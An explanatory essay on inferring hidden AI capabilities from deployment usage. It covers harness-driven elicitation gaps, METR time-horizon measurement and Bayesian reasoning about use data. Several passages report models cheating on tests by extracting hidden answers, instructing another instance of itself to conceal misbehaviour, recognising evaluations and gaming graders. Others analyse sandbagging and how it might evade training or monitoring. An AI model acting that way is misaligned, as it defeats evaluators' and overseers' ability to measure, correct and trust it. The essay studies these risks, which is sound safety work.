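# Inferring hidden AI capabilities from how deployed systems are used

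## Capability, use, and why tests miss some abilities

AI companies and outside testers judge what an AI system can do mainly by setting it tasks and scoring the results. Once a system is on sale, the record of what people use it for provides a second kind of evidence, which often conflicts with the test results. Inferring hidden capabilities from use means reasoning from that record to abilities that the tests did not show.

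In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, reached the upper limit of what the AI-testing nonprofit METR could measure. The model finished some software tasks that take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Companies still hesitated to hand over work, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a post about the result in the newsletter Faster, Please!, attributed their hesitation to a lack of trust.

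In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam suspects that tests overstate what AI systems can do. He looked at how often AI agents (models that act step by step with tools) succeed at real work inside Google and OpenAI. They had an 80% success rate on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after he adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Either the tests overstate ability, or something else, such as distrust, price or workplace rules, limits use. Tests can also miss abilities that a system has.

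Capability, or ability, means what a system would do on a task given good instructions, tools and a real attempt. For a pianist at an audition, it is what she would play on a tuned piano with the score in front of her and a reason to play well. A hidden capability is an ability the system has but tests have not shown, as when the pianist can improvise beautifully but the jury asks only for scales. Elicitation means drawing out a system's best performance through prompting, tools, extra computation or further training, much as someone might tune the piano and let the pianist warm up. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test draws out and what better elicitation of the same system would draw out, like the difference between her playing on a broken upright and on a concert grand the same afternoon.

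Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, usually on a test, for example to avoid the consequences of doing well. Usage data are records of what people ask deployed systems to do and what the systems then do. They include logs, transcripts, spending, survey answers, and counts of tokens, the units of text by which companies bill use. If a task never appears in these records, the system may be unable to do it, or users may never have asked.

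A test can miss an ability because the testers didn't elicit it, because the system concealed it, or because the test can't measure it. Better prompts and tools will reveal an ability that weak prompting missed. They may not reveal one that the system is concealing, and they can't fix a test whose hardest task is too easy.

### Abilities that the set-up fails to draw out

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To test it on anything longer than answering a question, testers wrap it in software, called a harness or scaffold, that passes its actions to the test environment and determines how much of its own history it can see. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, guidance from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists common ways to improve the same model's performance: prompting it to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line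 or the internet, generating many answers and keeping the best, and having several copies criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have.

A case from September 2026 shows how large the elicitation gap can be. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players must discover by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning, and their score depends on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses and published both results the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

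The harnesses differ mostly in memory. Under the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
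|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The fair comparison, at maximum effort, is 62.7% in the Standard setup against 98.6% with memory. With memory, the effort setting hardly mattered. Even with effort set to none, the model beat its best Standard result by 34 points. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlighted this comparison. The runs with memory also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098 at maximum effort.

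An elicitation gap this large can be mistaken for progress. Many press reports, including TNW's launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested under the Standard harness. With both models under that harness, the increase was from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still very large, but a good part of the reported jump came from the software around the model.

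OpenAI had found the mechanism two months earlier while looking into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped text with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI benefits from high scores, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra also support this explanation.

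OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on two-dimensional puzzles strange because of what the model had done elsewhere. It had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed* on a public stream. The management scholar Ethan Mollick had shown it winning a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. Given this record, something other than the model's own limits probably caused the low score. Evidence from use led OpenAI to an ability that the test had missed.

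Which of Astra's scores reflects its real ability is arguable. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as an even comparison between companies' models, and expects a future general intelligence to succeed under it. By the definition of capability used here, the higher score is the better estimate, because OpenAI runs its own products with retained reasoning and compaction. The model's own ability is harder to isolate when it can use tools. In a third set-up, where Astra could write and run code, it built maze solvers and planners for individual games, and ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. All these results come from closed, rule-bound games, which ARC Prize does not consider representative of the open-ended real world.

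Users also fail to elicit some abilities. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to grasp what the user wanted. He finds it highly useful for people who know how to extract its intelligence, though he reports that feedback has mostly been negative. This is one commentator's reading of scattered reactions, but if he is right, ordinary use of the model understates what it can do, much as the Standard harness did for its predecessor.

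### Abilities beyond the top of the test

Much of the argument about tests and use turns on the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of the successful times; for the rest it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. It then runs the AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to success against task length. With length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

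p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t the human time for the task, b the steepness with which success falls off, and h the 50% horizon, since p is one half when t equals h. The 80% horizon lies on the same curve at h / 4^(1/b). With b = 1, that is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and the agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person. Success also varies from task to task. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone whose work resembles the tasks it always failed has good reason to stop delegating that work, whatever the average success rate.

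To estimate h, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls this bracketing, where tasks the model can do set a lower bound and tasks it cannot do set an upper bound. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, the upper bound became less certain. METR estimated h at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has few very long tasks and that the human completion times for these are more often guesses.

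Choices in the analysis also matter more near the ceiling. In a March post on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that correcting one statistical mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less. METR added a warning to its tracker that values above 16 hours were unreliable.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR evaluated in June 2026, made the problem worse by cheating. METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways. Counting the cheating attempts as failures, which is METR's standard practice, gave about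 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding them gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours, the upper end being more than five years of full-time work). Counting them as successes gave over 270 hours.

The scoring rules differ so much because nobody observed how the model would have done without cheating, and each rule fills that gap differently. A cheating attempt does not show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving such attempts out avoids assuming either answer, but it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that the estimate most needs. The exploits do show skill at finding exploits, but METR was not trying to measure that. METR regarded none of the three figures as robust. It instead used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

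*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports METR's next round of measurements, using a new suite that includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks allow tests to measure greater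 ability on work that a computer can check. Open-ended work needs human judges, who are slow and may disagree, so measurement of that work will probably lag.

METR's task design supports the suspicion that tests overstate what AI systems can do. The tasks are self-contained and well specified, a program can check whether they were completed successfully, and the human baseline is closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the chart. He quotes METR's list of what the tasks mostly lack, including other agents to deal with, scarce resources and mistakes that have consequences. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when it scores their work holistically rather than by algorithm.

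These differences may explain much of the discrepancy Naam reports. He notes that a specialist may need as little as a tenth of the time METR's generally skilled programmers take. If the full tenfold difference applied, his ratios of 33 and 41 would fall to about 3.3 and 4.1. Messier work could plausibly explain the rest. The longer estimates are also extrapolated from a general capability index, so they contain some error.

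### Abilities that a system conceals

Sandbagging is harder to study because, when it succeeds, the score looks the same as inability. A system that underperforms only on tests must be able to tell a test from ordinary use, so testers look for signs that a model recognises when it is being evaluated. METR, which had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's raw reasoning, observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the evaluation environment in the model. OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to instruct another instance of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

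This is far from proof of sandbagging, because the cheating that METR documented raised scores, and sandbagging would lower them. But a model that can recognise a test and sometimes hides what it has done meets two of the requirements for sandbagging. METR wrote under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

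OpenAI discovered the incidents through records of use, by monitoring its internal deployments. METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved openly enough for this monitoring to catch it. A later model with a cleaner record might be behaving better, or it might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR holds that a traditional evaluation before release cannot determine which, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

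Recognising a test can also raise a model's score. Zvi thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match what the user intended. The model could then score well and still disappoint users without having any hidden ability.

### From test results and use to ability

A system has an ability if it can do the task in some reasonable set-up. One genuine success is enough to show this. A failure rules out only the set-up in which it happened, and the system may still succeed with a better memory, a clearer prompt or a larger token budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% result was accurate for one harness but a poor guide to what the model could do.

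A pass proves an ability only if the model did the task rather than cheating by finding the answer. Luck matters less on long tasks, and repeated runs reduce its effect. A pass also proves only the abilities the task required, so success at self-contained programming problems does not show how well the system would handle a muddled request from a colleague.

If skilled testers give a system good prompts, suitable tools and plenty of computation, and it still fails every time, the most likely explanation is that it lacks the ability. METR tunes its set-up on a small group of practice tasks before the main run to remove spurious failures. But repeated failures would add little evidence of inability if the system underperformed whenever it detected a test, because it would then fail under every set-up the testers tried.

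People use deployed systems in far more set-ups than any tester could try, often with something at stake. One could draw two inferences from this use. The first is based on uptake, meaning observed use for a task. If people keep giving a system the task, it can probably do it. The second is based on a shortfall, meaning less use than one would expect if the system were capable. The system probably can't do a task if most people who could hand it over don't.

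Patterns of use can mislead for reasons unrelated to the system's abilities. Staff may use a system because their employer requires it, and people may avoid a capable system because they distrust it or have never learned to prompt it. How much a pattern of use should change someone's belief that a system has an ability depends on how likely that pattern would be if the system lacked the ability. Anthropic and OpenAI both claim that people use AI systems for much less than the systems can do, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". If they are right, use will tend to fall short even where a system has the ability.

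## What use and non-use imply: the reasoning

Whether an accountant has an AI system reconcile two ledgers depends on more than whether the system can do it. She needs access to the system and has to know, or at least suspect, that it can handle the job. Handing the job over has to save her more time or money than it takes. She also needs some way to check the result, because an error she can't find may do more harm than the saved hours are worth. Others can learn from her decision only if it leaves a record, such as a log entry, an invoice or a survey answer.

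Let a, k, g, v and r stand for the probabilities of these five conditions: access, knowledge, gain, verification and record. If the system is capable, the probability u of observing use is

u = P(use | capable) = a × k × g × v × r

where the vertical bar means "given that the system is". The losses compound quickly. With each condition at 80%, u is only 33%, so an observer would see no use in two out of three cases where the ability exists. For u to reach 90%, each condition needs a probability of about 98%.

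Multiplying the factors like this assumes that they are independent, meaning that learning that one holds doesn't change the chance of another. They probably aren't independent, because people who would gain a lot from delegating a task will pay for access and find out what the system can do. If half of all accountants have access and half would gain, independence implies that a quarter meet both conditions, but if they are the same half, the true figure is 50%. The product is exact if each factor is estimated only among people who meet the earlier conditions, so that g becomes the chance of gaining for someone who already has access and knows of the ability. However, the data for such estimates rarely exist.

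People also use systems for tasks the systems can't do, with probability q = P(use | not capable). They do this because they are trying the system out, because they miss its errors, or because someone rewards them for using it. A user who can check the work will give more of it to a capable system and soon stop giving it to an incapable one, so checking raises u and lowers q. Continued use is better evidence of capability than a first attempt, because people make the first attempt before they know how it will turn out.

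"Use" also needs a precise definition before anyone can estimate u and q. Whether or not the system has the ability, one accountant is far more likely to try it once than a tenth of all accountants are to rely on it every month.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. For observed use the ratio is u/q. For silence, meaning no observed use, it is (1 − u)/(1 − q). Bayes' rule then gives the change in belief:

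odds after the observation = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who starts with a belief of 50% starts at odds of one to one, so they end up with odds equal to the ratio.

### Three cases

The numbers below are invented for illustration. In each case the observer starts at 50%.

Case A is a profitable task whose result users can check, such as rewriting a company's old payroll program in a modern language and comparing the payslips. Suppose the chance of seeing use is 0.9 if the system is capable (u) and 0.05 if it isn't (q). Observed use is then 18 times more likely if the system is capable, so it raises belief in the capability from 50% to about 95%. Seeing no use has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.95, or about 0.11, and lowers belief from 50% to about 10%.

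In case B no one gains by trying. Composing crosswords in Old Norse might be an example. With u at 0.02 and q at 0.001, non-use is almost certain whether or not the system has the ability, so observing it leaves belief at about 49.5%. If someone did use the system for this, the evidence would be as strong as in case A, with a ratio of 20, but the observer has only about a 1% chance of seeing such use.

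In case C, people are rewarded for use regardless of results, which is the concern with usage targets like those at Meta and Amazon. With u at 0.95 and q at 0.8, observing use raises belief only to about 54%.

| Case | u | q | Belief after use | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: profitable and checkable | 0.9 | 0.05 | 95% | 10% |
| B: no one gains by trying | 0.02 | 0.001 | 95% | 49.5% |
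| C: rewarded regardless of results | 0.95 | 0.8 | 54% | 20% |

In case C, non-use is much more informative than use. If staff avoid a tool even though their employer rewards them for using it, the tool may well be bad at the job.

How much to trust these results depends on which of the two inputs is uncertain. Evidence from use depends mostly on q, how often people use systems that don't work. If q in case A were 0.3 instead of 0.05, use would raise belief only to 75%, whereas lowering u to 0.6 would still leave it at 92%. Evidence from non-use depends mostly on u, how often people would use a system that does work. With u at 0.6, non-use would leave belief at about 30% instead of 10%, while raising q to 0.3 would barely change it. Estimating u is harder than estimating q because it requires an estimate of all five conditions.

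The conclusion also depends on the starting belief, so two people who see the same logs and agree on every likelihood can still disagree about whether the system has an ability. Someone who gave the payroll ability a 10% chance should raise that to 67% after seeing it used. Someone who began at 90%, perhaps because of strong test results, should drop to about 49% after seeing no use.

It is also easy to count the same evidence many times. Ten independent reports of use under case C would have a combined ratio of about 5.6 and raise belief to 85%. But if all ten come from one company with one usage target, they share a cause and together provide little more evidence than the first alone.

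### One observed rate, several unknown causes

In practice an observer usually sees a rate. Suppose logs show that people hand over 12% of the tasks in some line of work. Call this rate s, and let c be the share of those tasks that the system can do. Now u and q are the shares that people hand over, and that show up in the logs, among the tasks it can and can't do. Then

s = c × u + (1 − c) × q

This is one equation with three unknowns, so the same logs are consistent with very different levels of ability. The system might be able to do 80% of the tasks, with people handing over 15% of those and nothing else, which would be a very large overhang of the kind that Anthropic and OpenAI claim. It might be able to do 15%, with people handing over 80% of those, which would be a small overhang. Or it might be able to do none of them, with people handing over 12% anyway because they are experimenting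 or meeting a target.

Economists call this an identification problem. Several sets of causes fit the data equally well, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't distinguish between them. With a log of ten billion conversations, we could estimate s very precisely, but c would be as uncertain as before.

The rate alone gives a minimum for c if one can limit q. Solving for c gives (s − q)/(u − q), provided u is larger than q. Since u can't exceed 1, c must be at least (s − q)/(1 − q). If people hand over 5% of the tasks that the system can't do, it can do at least 7% of the tasks. Finding a maximum for c requires a minimum value for u. If people would also hand over at least 60% of the tasks the system could do, it can do at most 13%. Usage data establish a minimum for ability more easily than a maximum, because critics who say that distrust or workplace rules hold people back dispute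 any such minimum for u.

To separate the causes, an observer needs a change that moves one of them and leaves the others mostly alone.

A price cut changes what users gain from the system but not what it can do. In the first possibility above, it might double the share of feasible tasks that people hand over, from 15% to 30%, raising overall use to 24%. In the second, use could never exceed 15%, since the system can't do more than that. A rise to 24% would then rule out the second explanation, unless the lower price had merely led people to try the system on tasks it fails. A reasonable check is whether they keep using it after the first month.

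A new release at the same price changes the system's ability. If use for a task jumps on the day of the release and stays up, the old system's inability probably limited use before. But releases also bring publicity and new features, which improve users' knowledge and access. Publicity should raise use both for tasks the new model does much better and for tasks on which it hardly improved, so comparing the two helps isolate the effect of ability.

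Removing a usage target lowers q. Suppose that, without the target, 70% of teams would keep using a capable system for a task and 10% would keep using an incapable one. If a team keeps using the system, the likelihood ratio is seven, which raises the probability that the system is capable from 50% to 88%. If the team stops, that probability falls from 50% to 25%. With the target in place, the same team's behaviour would have revealed almost nothing about the system's capability.

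A verified outcome shows whether the system succeeded, so the user's motive hardly matters. If a computer checks a mathematical proof, a system that can't produce such proofs has only a tiny chance of passing. With u at 0.3 and q at 0.001, a verified success is 300 times as likely if the system has the capability as if it doesn't, and belief rises above 99%. The absence of a verified success is much weaker evidence and leaves belief at about 41%.

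These changes usually happen together. AI companies often cut prices when they release a new model, and an employer may drop a target because staff have found better tools. An observer then has to argue about which change affected use, so the original problem remains in a milder form.

### What a choice reveals

Economists faced a version of this problem in studying consumers. In 1938 Paul Samuelson pioneered what became revealed preference theory, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. Someone who takes x when y was also available has revealed a preference for x. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory starts from choice and treats a preference ordering as a formal description of it. Consistency is therefore a property of the choices themselves. A shopper who picks apples over pears today and pears over apples tomorrow, from the same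 bowl, violates the theory's basic requirement of consistency, while one who always picks apples satisfies it, whatever their reason.

Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that defining preference as whatever someone chooses reveals very little about the person. Under that definition, any consistent person seems to be maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. He argued that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and that personal welfare may be only one of them.

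The accountant's log entry has the same weakness. It would be identical whether she used the system because it is good at reconciling ledgers, because her manager counts logins, or because she was curious. The entry shows only that she preferred using the system to the alternatives she had at the time, which is not enough to estimate a likelihood ratio.

Changing the alternatives can change what someone chooses for reasons unrelated to the options themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dinner guest who politely declines the last apple but would have taken it if there had also been an orange, though she likes apples just as much in both situations. Similarly, an employee might decline AI help on work that colleagues will see but accept it on work they won't, even though her opinion of the system is the same in both cases.

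Complex choices depend on what people expect to happen as well as on what they want, according to an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to the philosopher Daniel Hausman. Choosing between two sweets may need little more than a taste for one of them, but choosing a degree depends on what one thinks it will lead to. Delegation is more like choosing a degree. Someone who tried a weak model two years ago and gave up is acting sensibly on a two-year-old belief. Her non-use is evidence of what she believes, but it is evidence about the current system only if that belief is still accurate.

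Sen also pointed out that when people choose at different times, it is hard to tell inconsistent choices from changing tastes. With AI systems, the product may change too. A programmer who stops using a coding assistant in spring and returns to it in autumn may have changed her mind, or she may be using a better model under the same name.

There are ways to learn more about people's preferences than from their choices alone. Sen thought economists had other sources of information, and the obvious one is to ask people. *Revealed Preferences with Plural Motives* (Silva-Leander and Seth, 2017) extends Samuelson's model to people who act from both self-interested and moral motives that an observer can't see, but it relies on assumptions about how those motives work.

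To infer ability, however, the observer only needs to know whether the user's motive would have led to the same behaviour if the system had failed at the task. An egoist who wants a correct ledger so he can get home early and an altruist who wants one to protect a charity's funds provide equally good evidence of ability, because both would stop using the system if the ledgers came out wrong. Someone who needs twenty logged sessions by Friday would keep using it. Sen's objection is therefore serious for case C but much less so for case A, where people suffer the consequences of bad results themselves.

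### Users as a search process

One argument for paying attention to use is that users try far more things than any evaluator can. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. If query i has probability pᵢ of producing some behaviour, the chance of seeing that behaviour at least once in n queries is

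1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million queries will almost certainly produce it.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a small set of queries could forecast unwanted behaviour in a large deployment, mainly the release of harmful information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured each query's probability of success rather than whether it succeeded, since that probability is often small but above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. They then converted the ten highest probabilities into scores, using −log(−log p). For scores this high, the top score rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they could extend the line to much larger numbers. In forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000,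 86% of the predictions about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk from the query most likely to succeed about a third of the time.

Those results isolate the effect of scale, because the small and large samples came from the same pool of queries. Jones and colleagues note that the mix of queries can also differ between testing and deployment. For hidden abilities, I expect the mix to matter at least as much as the volume, since people search where they expect to gain something.

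Suppose one in a trillion queries concerns a given task, and the system succeeds at the task half the time. A billion queries then have about a 0.05% chance of containing at least one success. An evaluator who thinks of the task and tries it ten times has a 99.9% chance of seeing at least one. Evaluators are therefore better than users at finding abilities that they can name but nobody is asking for, as in case B. Users have the advantage when somebody wants an ability that no evaluator thought of.

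A search this large also produces some successes by luck. Someone guessing at ten questions with four options each will get them all right about once in a million attempts, so a billion attempts would yield roughly 950 perfect scores. A striking answer posted online is weaker evidence than the same answer to a question an evaluator chose in advance, because users rarely post failures. Luck can't plausibly explain a working payroll program, though, because too many parts have to be right at once.

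Evaluators can partly make up for their small numbers by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or by training it further on the task, which most users can't do. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Clymer treats a red team (testers who act as hostile users) as a substitute for the users a developer worries about, and judges how good a substitute it is by comparing the two groups' labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. But they don't match everyone who works on openly published models, and those people keep finding better methods. Clymer proposes repeating the evaluation as methods improve, which works only while the developer still controls the model and can respond.

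For dangerous tasks, users' search is also partly hidden. People who succeed have reason to conceal it, so r is low, and misuse reports cover only the attempts that someone caught.

### Concealment and tasks that people can check

The model so far applies only to a capable system that makes a real attempt whenever someone asks. If the system might hold back in ordinary use, u needs a sixth factor for the chance that it tries. Setting this factor at 0.5 in case A lowers u from 0.9 to 0.45, and silence then leaves belief in the ability at 37% instead of 10%. The factor is not needed for a system that holds back only on tests, because its users would still benefit from the ability and the records would show it.

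Sandbagging is measured against the model's true capability, which *Propensities Please* (2026) points out may be unknown. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that outside auditors can fail to detect deliberate underperformance.

Removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith hypothesises that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do any task it is capable of, as long as people can check whether it has done the task and the model isn't wildly superhuman. His example is a computer that its owners don't know how to hack. Only a successful hacker could make a blue banana appear on it, so the banana would show the owners that a hack had worked. If the hypothesis is right, they could probably train a model that is able to hack the computer to do so, even if it would strongly prefer not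 to.

The argument for this hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, the check shows whether an attempt succeeded, and training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers towards whatever scores better. A human spy can do good work for an employer while keeping other loyalties, but nobody adjusts the spy's brain a little after each task. Carlsmith himself is unsure whether the hypothesis is true.

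The main objection concerns tasks that people can check but can't perform. Reinforcement learning rewards a model's own successful attempts, so it has nothing to reward if the model never succeeds. If the task were hacking a computer, its owners would see a long series of failed attempts and not know what a better one looks like. An extreme example is a secret passphrase that a model would share only with other copies of itself. People could check whether a phrase works, but the model could make the right one so unlikely to appear in training that training would never reward it.

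One reply is that sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is risky for the model because it may not know which tasks people can already do, perhaps with help from other AI systems. If it sandbags on one of those tasks, people can train it on correct examples, and that training may change the motives it was trying to protect. This risk makes sandbagging a poor strategy in many situations. But the argument depends on the model's uncertainty, which could shrink, and it offers little reassurance about tasks the model is confident people can't do.

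The word "capable" is also ambiguous. If it means that a little training would get the model to do the task, the hypothesis is true by definition. The hypothesis has more content if "capable" means that the model would succeed if it tried to do the task for its own purposes. It would then be false if a model failed to find a security flaw throughout training and exploited the same flaw once deployed. Even if the hypothesis is sound, applying it would take a lot of work. A developer might manage an intensive effort on ten abilities but not on a thousand, and would have to hope that removing the tendency to hold back on the ten also removed it on the rest.

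The experimental evidence fits both the hypothesis and the main objection to it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models built to underperform could resist reinforcement learning meant to draw out their abilities, but that training on worked examples quickly recovered those abilities. Someone has to be able to produce the worked examples, so this result is more reassuring for tasks people can perform than for tasks they can only check.

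Under Clymer's conditions in the Redwood Research post, a developer would have to show either that sandbagging is unlikely in the first place or that the developer's training both acts against it and removes it before treating a low score as a limit on what the model will do.

A developer can cite three signs that a model is unlikely to be underperforming deliberately: it doesn't come up with underperforming as a strategy, its scores follow the trend from earlier models, and its performance drops in the normal way as problems get harder. Clymer thought that models at the time could barely, if at all, do the reasoning this strategy requires, but METR's observations of GPT-5.6 Sol have since weakened that part of the argument. The other two signs are useful only where people know roughly how well a model should do, and for unfamiliar abilities they often don't.

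The alternative can fail in two ways. First, training acts against sandbagging only if the model would also hold back on the training tasks. With ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for testing, a model might underperform on just one of the test tasks and never be corrected. Second, training removes the behaviour only if holding back lowers the model's score. This requires graders who can tell a weak attempt from a good one, or demonstrations as good as what the model could do alone. AI agents often work best by methods that people wouldn't use, so an agent trained to imitate people might do worse than it could. In one set of research tasks, agents ran the scoring program about eight times as often as the human participants did.

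Developers can test their methods on models deliberately built to underperform and see whether training recovers the known ability. Redwood Research treats this as useful but limited evidence, because a model that came to sandbag on its own might do so differently, and because nobody can run the test on an ability no one has seen yet.

Commercial use makes concealment harder for some tasks than for others. Redwood Research notes that a model that underperformed at AI research in general would be up against large numbers of engineers trying to improve it at that work. Concealment is also hard for payroll programs and other work in case A, where customers want results, can check them, and complain to a company that has a strong incentive to train the fault away. If nobody reports a model doing such tasks, that is decent evidence that it can't, even if sandbagging is a serious possibility. For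 work that few people want, or whose quality nobody can judge, both the training signal and users' search for the capability are weak.

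## Usage logs: how much people delegate

Companies that run AI agents can see how long an agent works before a person steps in, which measures delegation more directly than a count of users or messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from two sources. The first is the company's public API, through which other firms' software calls its Claude models. Anthropic sees only single actions there, such as running a command or sending an email, because it cannot reliably link one request to the next. The second is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish. The findings on how long agents work alone all come from Claude Code.

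### How long Claude Code works before it stops

In a Claude Code session, a user types an instruction, and Claude reads files, edits code and runs commands, then waits for the next instruction. Each stretch of work is a turn, timed from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. A typical session has about four turns, according to a later Anthropic study, so roughly one session in 250 includes a turn that long.

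Users also supervised differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve its own actions automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that users have little reason to interrupt when they approve every step, but have to watch for trouble and step in once they let the agent run.

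The approval curve may exaggerate how much individual people changed. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so users who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing from the start to let the agent run. Comparing them with beginners mixes the effect of experience with a selection effect, and only following the same accounts over time would separate the two.

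Claude often ends turns itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. When Claude stopped, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases they interrupted because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. A short turn can therefore mean that the agent lacked information only the user had, rather than that the user distrusted it or that it was unable to do the task.

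Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded.

### Whether smooth growth implies unused ability

Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that existing models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Its evidence is that Claude's longest turns grew steadily across several model releases. If ability alone determined how long Claude worked, the length of these turns should have jumped with each release. Other things must therefore have contributed, such as users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product.

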